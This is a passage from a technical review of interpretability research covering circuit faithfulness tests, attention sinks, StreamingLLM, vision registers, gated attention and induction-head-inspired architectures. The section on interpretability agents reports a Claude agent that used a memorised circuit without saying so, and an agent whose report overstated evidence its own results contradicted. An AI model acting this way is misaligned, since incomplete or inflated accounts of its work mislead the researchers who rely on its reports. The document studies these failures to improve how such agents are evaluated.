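To measure a circuit's faithfulness, researchers have to ablate, or replace, the signals outside it, and each choice of replacement tests a slightly different claim. Replacing the signals with zeros also removes any constant value that later components rely on. Replacing them with averages keeps that constant but removes what varies between prompts. Replacing them with signals from a corrupted prompt keeps everything that prompt has in common with the original.

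The choice of replacement activations can make a large difference. On two tiny networks with known circuits, ACDC did poorly with activations from corrupted prompts but recovered the circuits perfectly with zeros. In MIB, attribution patching had a CMD of 0.03 on IOI in GPT-2 small when it used corrupted prompts and 0.29 when it used averages. Part of this gap arises because MIB also uses corrupted prompts to evaluate every circuit.

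Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, found that for IOI and the year-comparison task, replacing every signal in the model with its corrupted version did less damage than replacing only those in the circuit. This did not happen when they replaced the signals with zeros. They concluded that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

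They also devised three strict tests. The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outperform each other on a random prompt. The independence test checks whether removing the circuit leaves a network whose performance is unrelated to the original model's. The minimality test checks whether any of the circuit's connections are unnecessary, by comparing each with connections added at random.

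| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two synthetic circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Repeating a sequence (induction) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Comparing years | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the IOI circuit and about half of those in the year-comparison circuit without making either less faithful. A circuit fails the equivalence test if it reliably does even slightly worse than the model, so a circuit that fails can still be useful. The IOI and year-comparison circuits were both more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. A pass can also mislead, because a circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests unless there is evidence against it, and the researchers did not measure how often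 these tests miss a real flaw.

These failures also affect the evidence for automated methods. Early studies scored a method by how closely its circuit matched a hand-found one, which penalises the method for leaving out unnecessary connections that the hand-found circuit includes. Hanna and colleagues also found that circuits could score well by overlapping heavily with hand-found ones without reproducing the model's behaviour. Faithfulness, which measures how well a circuit reproduces that behaviour, is a better test, though several different circuits can pass it for the same behaviour.

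### Agents that explain circuits

Automated discovery produces a list of components, and someone still has to work out what each one does. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, gave this job to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model. The agent received the components of six published circuits. For each component, it examined some initial results, proposed three to five hypotheses, and chose further experiments, making about 14 tool calls on average. GPT-5 then judged which of the human experts' descriptions each of the agent's explanations matched.

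The agent often agreed with the experts, but so did a simpler system in which Claude saw a fixed set of results and answered once. By this measure, choosing its own experiments gave the agent no consistent advantage.

Agreement with experts turned out to be a weak test because some of the expert descriptions are doubtful, and an agent that correctly rejected one would lose marks. For example, researchers had labelled one attention head in the small model Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", but on 150 ordinary texts the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

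Claude had also memorised the IOI circuit. When asked directly, it listed the heads and their roles without running any experiments. During the analysis it never mentioned recognising the task, and its explanations mostly avoided the original paper's terms, so the researchers could easily have missed the memorisation. For another circuit, it could guess an algorithm close to the published one.

Haklay and colleagues tested how much Claude relied on memorisation by mixing the IOI results with scrambled versions of them. Accuracy fell sharply once the scrambled share passed 70%, so memorisation can't fully explain Claude's performance. Below 70%, accuracy barely changed, either because of memorisation or because the pattern was still detectable through the noise.

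They also propose a test that needs no expert answers. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. They used this to score how well a proposed grouping of heads fits together, from −1 to 1. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the experts' groups scored 0.21, random groups −0.28, and the agent's groups 0.03 on average. On that circuit, the score correlated with agreement with the experts (0.74), but it did not on the Pythia version of the same task (0.03). The test checks only the grouping, so it would not detect a wrong description of a well-formed group.

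Circuits with known answers avoid the problem of doubtful expert labels. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) tests agents on partly synthetic circuits of this kind, although they are smaller and more orderly than many circuits in naturally trained models. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) instead checks the research itself by running the code behind agents' reports. In one report on IOI, an agent concluded that its circuit strongly supported its hypothesis, but its own results showed that the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance.

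## Attention sinks, register tokens and long-context inference

Attention heads often put much of their attention on tokens that carry no useful information. Knowing why has helped engineers run language models on very long texts and improve vision models. Researchers study circuits mainly to explain how a model does a particular task, and this simpler observation has had more practical use.

### Why attention collects on the first token

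At each token, an attention head compares a query vector with a key vector from every token so far, which gives the scores $x_1, \dots, x_N$. A function called softmax turns these scores into weights, and the head outputs a weighted average of the tokens' value vectors $v_i$:

$$a_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{x_j}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i v_i.$$

A head's attention weights add up to 1, and none can be exactly zero. A head that copies names has nothing to copy in many sentences, but it still has to distribute its full weight over the available tokens. It can avoid disturbing the residual stream by putting most of the weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero.

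Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, saw this in BERT, an older model that reads a whole text at once. One head gave almost all of its attention to full stops, commas and the markers between sentences, all of which had small value vectors. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found that in models that write text one token at a time, the surplus attention goes to the first few tokens, which they called attention sinks. Above the two lowest layers of Llama-2-7B, the heads attend heavily to the first token, whatever it is. The researchers think this happens because these models can't look ahead, so the first token is the only one that every other token can see.

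This explanation implies that sinks should behave differently in a model that attends to both earlier and later tokens. They do in diffusion language models, which fill in masked text over several passes. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that sinks in these models move or vanish between passes, and that masking them causes only minor damage.

### StreamingLLM

A language model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. The cache grows with the text, and the obvious way to limit it is to keep only the most recent tokens. When Xiao and colleagues did this with Llama-2-13B and a window of 1,024 tokens, perplexity on a long book rose to 5,158. When they kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, perplexity was 5.40. Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so the meaning of the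 original tokens hardly mattered.

Dropping the sink does so much damage because its exponentiated score makes up most of the softmax denominator. Suppose $e^{x}$ is 90 for the first token and totals 10 for all the recent ones, so the recent tokens share 10% of the attention weight. If the first token is dropped, they share 100%, and their contribution to the head's output grows tenfold. This happens in many heads at once, so later layers receive activations unlike any they received in training.

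StreamingLLM keeps the first four tokens and a window of recent ones. It numbers tokens by their place in the cache, so the position numbers never exceed those the model saw in training. Perplexity stayed stable over texts of 4 million tokens. With StreamingLLM, Llama-2-70B got 91.4% of easy science questions right in a continuous stream, about the same as when it answered them one at a time. With only the window of recent tokens, it got 0.1% right.

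StreamingLLM generated each token up to 22.2 times as fast as the only other method with acceptable quality, which recalculates the whole window for every new token. NVIDIA, Hugging Face and others have built StreamingLLM into their software for running models.

The theory did not determine how many tokens to keep. Xiao and colleagues chose four after a small sweep, which measured perplexity with the total cache size held constant:

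| First tokens kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 10.51 | 9.59 | 9.54 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 15.00 | 14.99 | 14.98 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 | 12.09 | 12.02 |
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 |

Of the models tested, only Llama-2 needed more than one initial token. An engineer with no theory who tried keeping a few tokens from different parts of the text would probably have found StreamingLLM too.

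The explanation was more useful as a guide to training. Xiao and colleagues suspected that models use several sinks because their training texts don't all begin with the same token. They trained a small model with a dedicated sink token at the start of every text. As predicted, it needed only that token as a sink, and its perplexity was 18.01. An ordinary model was only slightly worse, at 18.49 when it kept one initial token and 18.05 when it kept two.

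They also tested a proposal by Miller to add 1 to the softmax denominator:

$$a_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{1 + \sum_{j} e^{x_j}}.$$

The weights can then add up to less than 1, so a head can output almost nothing without using a sink. The model still relied on its first few tokens, however, and needed four of them to reach 18.01, which suggests that forced attention is not the only reason the model needs a sink.

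### Registers in vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into small patches and treats each as a token. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) investigated why Meta's DINOv2 was bad at helping an algorithm locate objects without labels, although its predecessor had been good at it. DINOv2's attention maps had bright spots in plain areas of background. The tokens there, about 2% of the total, had activations roughly ten times as large as those of other tokens.

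Darcet and colleagues used probes to find out what these tokens contained. A linear probe identified a token's position in the image 41.7% of the time for ordinary tokens but only 22.8% for the large ones. Another probe, which classified pictures of aircraft from a single token, was right 17.1% of the time with an ordinary token and 79.1% with a large one. The large tokens had apparently lost information about their own patch and gained information about the whole image. The researchers proposed that big, well-trained models learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse their tokens as scratch space.

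If vision transformers use some patch tokens to store information about the whole image, giving them blank tokens should make this unnecessary. Darcet and colleagues retrained three kinds of vision transformer with extra tokens, called registers, whose outputs they discarded. The patch tokens with unusually large norms disappeared in all three. With DINOv2, the share of images in which an object-discovery algorithm located an object rose from 35.3% to 55.4% on one dataset. With OpenCLIP, it fell slightly, from 38.8% to 37.1%.

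One register was enough to remove the bright spots, but the researchers compared several numbers and chose four. *Memory Transformers* had already used the same mechanism for translation in 2020, and the diagnosis gave a reason to try it on images.

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) looks for the cause of the large tokens inside the network. In OpenCLIP, these tokens first appear after the multilayer perceptron in layer 6, and fewer than ten of its neurons seem to produce them. By changing the activations of such neurons, the researchers could move the large values to any patches they chose, including a set that formed a heart. Changing random neurons had little effect.

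They then added a blank token to a trained model and moved the large values there, which gave the model a register without retraining. The table compares three versions of DINOv2. Higher scores are better, except for depth error.

| Version | Objects located | Segmentation | Depth error | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No registers | 32.2% | 48.2 | 0.387 | 86.3% |
| Trained registers | 56.2% | 49.1 | 0.382 | 86.7% |
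| Register added afterwards | 53.8% | 49.1 | 0.378 | 86.3% |

This is one of the clearest practical successes for a mechanistic hypothesis. The usual search for neurons that respond to something in the image would have missed these neurons, because their function has little to do with what the image shows. But in another use of the same neurons, a simple baseline worked about as well. CLIP can misclassify an object if someone writes a misleading word on it. Moving the large values onto the text reduced this attack's success rate from 50.5% to 7.5%, while painting over the text reduced it to 7.6%.

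The success of registers also doesn't establish that the large tokens are scratch space. Bondarenko and colleagues had seen large activations on background patches a few months before Darcet and colleagues, and attributed them to heads putting unwanted attention there. An extra token would help under either theory. Jiang and colleagues report that the large values are essential to the model, but a constant attention bias can replace them. That fits the unwanted-attention theory better, although their added registers also contained information about the whole image.

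### Which heads need the whole text

StreamingLLM keeps a model fluent, but the model can't use anything that has left the cache. A better method would reduce memory use only in the attention heads that don't need distant text.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, identified heads that do need it. They hid a sentence, the "needle", in a long unrelated text and asked the model to repeat it. They counted a token as copied by a head if the head attended most to that token in the needle at the moment when the model wrote it. If $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ the set that head $h$ copied, the retrieval score is

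$$\frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}.$$

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9, and only about 3% to 6% of heads averaged more than 0.1. Disabling the top 50 heads, about 5% of the total, brought every model's score on the needle test below 50, while disabling random heads did much less harm. When a model made up an answer, its retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token, the attention sink.

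An engineer could use these scores to decide which heads keep a full cache. *RazorAttention* does something similar, using heads' attention patterns on repeated tokens. Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DuoAttention*, argued that attention patterns are a poor guide because they ignore the value vectors and the effect on the model's output. They instead gave each key-value head (which several attention heads may share) an adjustable number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and blended two versions of its output:

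$$\text{output} = \alpha \cdot \text{full attention} + (1-\alpha) \cdot \text{streaming attention}.$$

Streaming attention uses only the sinks and recent tokens. Gradient descent adjusts each head's $\alpha$ to keep the model's final activations close to the original while pushing as many $\alpha$ values as possible towards zero, much like the learned masks for circuits. The engineer gives a full cache to the heads with the highest values.

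On Mistral-7B, this optimisation clearly beat choosing heads by attention pattern. Accuracy on most long-text tasks stayed close to the original with full caches for a quarter of the heads in Llama-2-7B and half of those in Llama-3-8B. Memory use fell by a factor of up to 2.55, and decoding was up to 2.18 times as fast. With full caches for half its heads, Llama-3-70B scored 47.1% on a coding test, compared with 47.9% for the full model and 5.6% for StreamingLLM with the same memory.

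Search did better in this comparison, but theory had defined the options. The streaming pattern came from the work on sinks, and the division into two kinds of head came from studying attention. The training data also reflected the retrieval hypothesis, since the model had to recall ten random passwords from a long text. Training on ordinary language modelling worked much worse. *CateKV* (2026) found that accuracy drops noticeably when DuoAttention gives fewer than 30% of heads a full cache, so a division into two types may be too crude when memory is very limited.

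Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Cache Me If You Can*, got good results from natural text. Their method, PruLong, learns which heads need a full cache by predicting the next token in varied long documents, and makes a yes-or-no choice for each head during training. It beat DuoAttention on most tasks and needed 12% less memory on recall tasks. But when the model had to learn from many examples in its prompt or use retrieved documents, a modified version of PyramidKV, which keeps individual tokens according to how much attention they receive, worked best.

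*BOSCH* (Ghaddar, Kobyzev and colleagues, 2026) compared a search with six fixed rankings of heads, but not with DuoAttention. The search tries sets of heads on needle tests, and the chosen heads then attend only to the latest 1,024 tokens. The table shows Qwen3-8B's average scores on LongBench, a set of mostly question-answering tasks, by the share of attention restricted. The original model scores 57.1.

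| Method | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict whole layers at regular intervals | 43.3 | 34.2 | 29.1 |
| Attention pattern (RazorAttention) | 41.2 | 29.2 | 25.7 |
| Attention pattern (APL, developed for BERT) | 51.1 | 34.7 | 25.3 |
| Estimated effect on the loss (Fisher) | 40.9 | 34.7 | 25.8 |
| Search (BOSCH) | 52.2 | 41.8 | 31.6 |

At 25%, one of the attention-based rankings performs almost as well as the search. But on needle tests with the smallest Qwen3 model, the same ranking scored 22.9 while RazorAttention scored 85.5. An engineer would therefore have to test the rankings to know which to trust.

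Ghaddar and colleagues think fixed rankings fail because a head's role can change once other heads lose their long-range access. The search results fit this explanation. Of the heads that the search restricted at 25%, 26% to 30% kept full access at 50%, which cannot happen with a fixed ranking. But some of this turnover may be noise, since different sets of heads can work equally well.

### Thirty variants and a gate

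A designer can change the attention formula so that heads don't need sinks, instead of working around them. Bondarenko and colleagues did this in 2023 because sinks come with very large activations, which make it hard to store activations with fewer bits. They reasoned that softmax can get close to zero only if its inputs are far apart, so training keeps pushing some activations higher. The same kind of large activations explain the success of Wanda's pruning score.

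One remedy stretches the softmax output slightly and clips it, so that attention weights can be exactly zero. In BERT, this reduced the largest activations from 735 to 20. After both models were converted to 8 bits, perplexity was 1,294 for the ordinary model and 4.55 for the modified one. Theory suggested the change but didn't determine how far to stretch, and stretching by a tenth as much barely helped. The other remedy multiplies each head's output by a learned number between 0 and 1, called a gate.

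Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, from Alibaba's Qwen team and several universities, approached gates by search. They compared about 30 variants, placing gates at five points in the attention layer and varying their form. The best was

$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(XW_\theta),$$

where $Y$ is the output of the heads, $X$ is the layer's input, $W_\theta$ is a learned matrix, $\odot$ multiplies matching entries and $\sigma$ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1. The table shows results for models with 15 billion weights.

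| Variant | Perplexity | Attention on first token |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 6.026 | 46.7% |
| Output gate, one value per dimension | 5.761 | 4.8% |
| Output gate, one value per head | 5.792 | 7.3% |
| Output gate shared by all heads | 5.801 | 30.1% |
| Gate on the value vectors | 5.820 | 29.7% |
| Output gate that ignores the input | 5.917 | 36.4% |
| Output gate limited to values above 0.5 | 5.900 | 45.1% |

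Adding extra heads with as many weights as the gate lowered perplexity only to 5.953. The gate also made training more stable, which allowed higher learning rates.

Qiu and colleagues explained the result after the comparison. In ordinary attention, there is nothing nonlinear between a head's value and output matrices, so together they amount to a single, limited linear step. A gate between them makes the step more flexible, which would explain why a gate after both did almost nothing. The best gates are also close to zero most of the time, so they can shut a head off when it has nothing to contribute. The researchers tested these ideas with further variants, including the last two in the table.

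Removing sinks seems to explain little of the improvement in perplexity. The gate shared by all heads achieved 85% of the best gate's gain, although the first token still received 30% of the attention. Sinks may matter more for long texts. The gated and ungated models were almost equal on a long-text benchmark at 32,000 tokens, but after Qiu and colleagues extended the models' context from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ungated one 31.7. They suspect that sinks adapt badly to the change in how the model encodes positions, but acknowledge that they have no rigorous explanation.

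Theory deserves some credit for the winning gate. Qiu and colleagues name Bondarenko and colleagues' paper as the closest earlier work. The gate in that paper closely resembles the sweep's variant with one value per head, which achieved 88% of the best gain. A mechanistic hypothesis had therefore led to a nearly optimal design two years before the sweep. But Bondarenko and colleagues proposed their gate to make models easier to compress, and only the sweep showed that a gate improves large models.

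Later work supports the idea that sinks let a head do nothing. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) found that gates that respond to the current activations eliminate sinks, but gates that are fixed or depend only on a token's position or identity do not. The paper concludes that a sink acts as an improvised gate.

By early 2026, several open-weight models had adopted one remedy or the other. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-Next uses gated attention. MiMo-V2-Flash and OpenAI's GPT-OSS instead add a learned number for each head to the softmax denominator, according to *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026). This is Miller's proposal with $e^s$ in place of 1, where $s$ is learned.

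The evidence for gates doesn't cover the longest texts. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out that Qiu and colleagues' results stop at 128,000 tokens and 15 billion weights, and that newer models differ in context length and architecture. GPT-OSS still has sinks and very large activations at its first token. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) suggests this is because its learned number lets a head discard attention but has no value vector, so the model may still use the first token to add a constant to its activations.

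## Induction heads and the design of sequence models

Gates modify attention, but some designers want to replace most of it to avoid the growing KV cache. A recurrent layer summarises the text so far in a state of fixed size, so processing the thousandth token takes no more computation than the tenth. Early language models built from such layers predicted text worse than transformers did. Researchers investigated why, basing some of their tests on a discovery about attention heads.

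### How an induction head works

An induction head continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, illustrate this with the opening of *Harry Potter*, where "The Dursleys" takes four tokens: "The", "D", "urs" and "leys". When a model that has already read the phrase once reaches "urs" again, the induction head helps it predict "leys".

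A head in an early layer attends from each token to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward. The residual stream at the first "leys" therefore records that "urs" came just before it. When "urs" appears a second time, an induction head in a later layer attends to the position with that record, the first "leys", and raises the score of "leys" as the next token.

The two heads together complete A B … A with B, whatever A and B are, so they also work on random tokens. The rule can also cause wrong predictions. After two mentions of "Mrs Dursley", the model predicts "D" after the next "Mrs", but the next name is Potter.

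Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text. They measured this as the drop in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, and studied 34 transformers. In models with more than one layer, the drop grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 in a short period early in training, and induction heads formed in the same period. A drop of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the right token about $e^{0.4} \approx 1.5$ times as much probability at the later position. One-layer models never formed induction heads, which need the output of a head in an earlier layer, and their drop in loss never grew much.

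The researchers then let each head blend a token's key vector with the previous token's:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1},$$

where $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a learned number between 0 and 1. This makes induction possible in a single layer. As predicted, one-layer models now showed the sudden improvement, and deeper models showed it earlier. In small models with only attention layers, disabling the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning.

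The evidence for large models was only correlational. Olsson and colleagues had few snapshots of these models' training and did not disable any heads, and they acknowledge that other mechanisms combining several heads might have formed at the same time. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later disabled induction heads in models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion weights. The two smaller models then predicted patterned synthetic sequences no better than chance, and the largest did much worse but stayed above chance. Disabling random heads did little harm. This strengthens the case that induction heads cause in-context learning, but it doesn't establish that they account for most of it on ordinary text.

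### H3, a layer built to pass two tests

A state space model is a recurrent layer that updates its state $x_i$ with each new input $u_i$ and reads its output from the state:

$$x_i = Ax_{i-1} + Bu_i, \qquad y_i = Cx_i + Du_i.$$

*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) tested two existing models of this kind, S4D and GSS, on two small tasks. In the induction task, a special token appears twice, and the model has to repeat whatever followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then "a", and has to answer "2". Both models did badly, and the researchers concluded that they lacked the ability to remember what came after a particular token and to compare tokens across the text.

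Their new layer, H3, supplies both with two state space models and two multiplications:

$$Q \odot \text{SSM}_{\text{diag}}\big(\text{SSM}_{\text{shift}}(K) \odot V\big).$$

The layer computes $Q$, $K$ and $V$ from the input, as in attention. Suppose it has to store the pair "a 2". When it reaches "2", the shift model still holds the previous token, "a". The first multiplication passes "2" to the diagonal model, which stores it, only because that previous token is "a". When "a" appears again, the second multiplication outputs the stored "2". The shift model therefore has the same role as the first head in an induction pair.

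The table shows accuracy on the two tasks for two-layer models, and perplexity on web text for language models with about 125 million weights.

| Layer | Induction task | Associative recall | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% | – | – |
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | – |
| GSS | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
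| Attention | 100.0% | 100.0% | 20.6 | – |

H3 closed most of the gap with attention, which is a success for a design based on a mechanism. But the hybrid results in the last column weaken the case for using H3 in practice. When two of the twelve layers were attention layers, both hybrids beat the transformer, and H3's lead over GSS shrank from 3.0 points to 0.2. A designer willing to keep two attention layers could have ignored the recall tests and done almost as well.

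The tests also draw less on the work on induction heads than it may seem. Associative recall was already an old task in machine learning, and Olsson and colleagues added a reason to think it mattered for language.

### Recall in real text

H3 and another architecture, Hyena, could pass the recall tests but still predicted text worse than attention models. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, trained 17 models to find out why. They focused on tokens that complete a pair of tokens seen earlier in the same text but rarely in training, such as a character's surname after the first name. A model is unlikely to have memorised these pairs, so it has to recall them from the text.

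Such tokens made up only 6.4% of the data but accounted for 82% of the average gap with attention. To calculate the share for one model, the researchers used

$$\frac{\Delta \log(\text{perplexity on recall tokens}) \times 0.064}{\Delta \log(\text{overall perplexity})}.$$

At the smaller of the two reported sizes, attention had a perplexity of 2.16 on recall tokens and Hyena had 5.00, a difference of 0.84 in log perplexity. Recall tokens were 6.4% of all tokens, so they contributed 0.054 to the overall difference in log perplexity. That overall difference was 0.052 (perplexities of 11.01 and 11.60), so recall explains the whole gap, and Hyena was slightly better on the other tokens. Greater size did not solve the problem, since an attention model with 70 million parameters recalled better than a Hyena model with 1.4 billion.

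The old tests had missed this because each text had only one question, always at the same position, and the vocabulary was tiny. Arora and colleagues replaced them with multi-query associative recall (MQAR), in which a model reads many pairs and then has to recall several of them. They also proved that attention can solve MQAR on longer texts without getting wider, while models like H3 and Hyena cannot, because they combine tokens at distances fixed in training and the distance between a name and its repetition varies. Hybrids that added attention only where the text required it closed 97.4% of the gap.

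The same group's next architecture, Based, is the subject of Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2024), in *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff*. They proved that a recurrent model's state must grow in proportion to the length of the text if it is to solve MQAR exactly. A designer therefore has to choose how much recall to give up for a smaller memory. Based uses linear attention, which in its simplest form stores every pair in one matrix:

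$$S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top, \qquad \text{output} = S_t^\top q_t = \sum_{i \le t} (q_t \cdot k_i)\,v_i.$$

If two keys overlap, a query for one also returns part of the other's value. The Based model therefore adds ordinary attention over a window of about 64 tokens, to compare nearby tokens precisely. The researchers chose this size because a GPU handles 64 tokens almost as fast as 16, not because of how models recall. The table compares models with about 1.3 billion weights.

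| | Transformer | Based | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 7.26 | 7.43 | 7.48 |
| Perplexity on recall tokens | 1.74 | 1.87 | 1.96 |
| Extracting facts from documents (FDA) | 73.2% | 24.4% | 12.9% |
| Extracting facts from web pages (SWDE) | 42.0% | 30.8% | 25.9% |
| Tokens generated per millisecond | 0.99 | 24.28 | 25.69 |

The Based architecture was better at recall than Mamba, then the strongest recurrent competitor, and ran at nearly the same speed. Its overall perplexity was only slightly worse than the transformer's, but it was still far behind at extracting facts from documents.

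In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) names H3 and Based as cases where the discovery of induction heads led to better models. That is fair for H3, but Based came at least as much from sorting prediction errors by type and from the proof about memory, neither of which required looking inside a trained model.

Later work also found that good recall doesn't require induction. *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) reports that transformers and Based store pairs by induction, while the other recurrent models seem to compute the association only at the end, in a single layer. Mamba came close to perfect accuracy this way. H3, whose design followed the induction mechanism most closely, failed the paper's version of the test.

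### Predicting rankings from small tasks

In *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures*, Poli, Thomas and colleagues (2024) turned the recall tests into a general method called MAD. It scores a small model on six tasks: three kinds of recall, selective copying, compressing a sequence into one token, and memorising fixed facts. The team tested 21 architectures, each with two blocks, and then trained more than 500 language models with 70 million to 7 billion weights to check MAD's predictions.

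Within one family, MAD scores were good predictors of performance at scale. The researchers improved Hyena in several steps, and versions with higher MAD scores also had lower perplexity at scale, at every compute budget. The check on Mamba was much weaker because it compared only the basic model with one hybrid. Across families the correlation was noisier, which is unfortunate because a designer choosing between families would gain the most from a quick test. Scores on the memorisation task were not predictive, possibly because all the architectures scored about the same.

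By a rough estimate, scoring one architecture with MAD takes only a few percent of the compute used to train one language model in the main comparison. A typical MAD run trains a model with about half a million weights on some 330 million tokens, which takes roughly $10^{15}$ arithmetic operations. Each language model took $2 \times 10^{19}$, or 20,000 times as many. Scoring an architecture takes about 400 runs because MAD varies the difficulty of each task and tries six training settings each time.

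MAD is a search, but theory supplies the tasks and so determines what the search measures. MAD also can't settle some important design choices. Its two-block models can't show how to arrange 24 layers, so Poli and colleagues compared twelve arrangements of Hyena and attention in full language models. Perplexity ranged from 9.25 to 9.52, and the worst result came from simple alternation, which the team had used elsewhere for convenience. In another sweep at scale, using attention in a quarter of the layers gave the lowest perplexity for a given amount of compute. When the team also counted the memory a model needs, the best share fell to 10%.

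### Choosing the mix of layers

Many recent hybrids also use one attention layer for every three recurrent ones. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) describes this layout in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and roughly the same ratio in Moonshot's Kimi Linear. Earlier hybrids used other ratios, such as one attention layer for every seven recurrent ones in Jamba.

Kimi Linear's ratio of linear-attention to full-attention layers came from a sweep. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports perplexities of 5.65 at 3:1, 5.66 at 1:1, 5.70 at 7:1 and 5.77 with full attention alone. The 3:1 and 1:1 results are practically equal, but a 1:1 model has twice as many layers that need a growing cache, so 3:1 was chosen for efficiency.

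Merrill, Li and colleagues (*Olmo Hybrid*, 2026) started from theory. Attention struggles with problems that require tracking a changing state step by step, and recurrent layers struggle with recall. The team proved that a mixture of the two can solve some problems related to running code that neither can solve alone. This is a good argument for mixing them, but it doesn't give a ratio, so the researchers ran a sweep on models with 60 million to 1 billion weights. A 3:1 ratio beat 1:1 and 7:1, and spreading the attention layers evenly beat putting them in the middle.

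The resulting 7-billion-weight model needed 49% fewer training tokens to match Olmo 3, its closest transformer counterpart, on the MMLU knowledge test. Merrill and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious why solving special formal problems should help with general knowledge, and offer a further theoretical argument that it should. *What Broke & Why* treats the agreement among Kimi, Olmo and Qwen on a 3:1 ratio as independent, but the Olmo paper cites both others, so the Olmo team at least knew which ratio to try.

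Theory can still improve a sweep by showing what to measure. In *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with six kinds of recurrent layer. General language performance hardly depended on the ratio of recurrent to attention layers, but recall improved considerably with more attention layers. A team that looked only at the loss might therefore have chosen far too few of them. The paper recommends ratios between 3:1 and 6:1. It also reports that the best recurrent layer on its own was not always the best in a hybrid, as the comparison of H3 and GSS had already suggested.

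MiniMax, another Chinese developer, used a hybrid for an earlier model but returned to full attention for M2. Sun writes in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* that small hybrids matched full attention on the usual benchmarks, and that their weaknesses in multi-step reasoning became obvious only at larger scale. The team then found a proxy measure for these weaknesses and improved the hybrids' results on it, without knowing whether the measure would still be valid for bigger models.

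MiniMax also tried to convert a trained model by limiting some of its attention to a sliding window. Retrieval and induction heads had formed early in training, and further training could hardly change them. Keeping full attention for exactly those heads would have helped, but Sun writes that it is "nearly impossible to discover them all from human priors". LMSYS (2025), an open-source AI group, reports that some variants used an analysis of induction heads to set the windows, but that every variant did extremely poorly on agent tasks and complex long texts. DuoAttention, which uses optimisation to find the heads that need the whole text, had more success with a similar problem.

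### Whether recall tests still predict performance

Designers of new recurrent layers still rely on MQAR, and *MDN* (2026) calls it "highly predictive of language modeling performance". But the standard version has become too easy. In *Voltic* (2026), seven models scored above 99.8%, so their scores were too close to rank them by. Some earlier failures on MQAR were due to poor tuning. *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (2025) found that results depend heavily on the learning rate, and that Mamba, when tested with more learning rates, could solve settings it had seemed to fail.

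In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) repeated the *Zoology* measurement on four newer recurrent layers, in models with about 340 million weights. The loss on recall tokens was 0.12 to 0.22 higher than with attention, while the difference on all other tokens was between −0.02 and 0.04. Recall tokens made up 1.7% of the data, partly because the corpus and tokenizer differed from those in *Zoology*. For one of the layers, DeltaNet, recall tokens therefore contribute 0.017 × 0.18 ≈ 0.003 to an overall gap of about 0.042, or 7%. Even if they were as common as in *Zoology*, they would account for about a quarter of the gap. KDA, the recurrent layer in Kimi Linear, has no overall gap.

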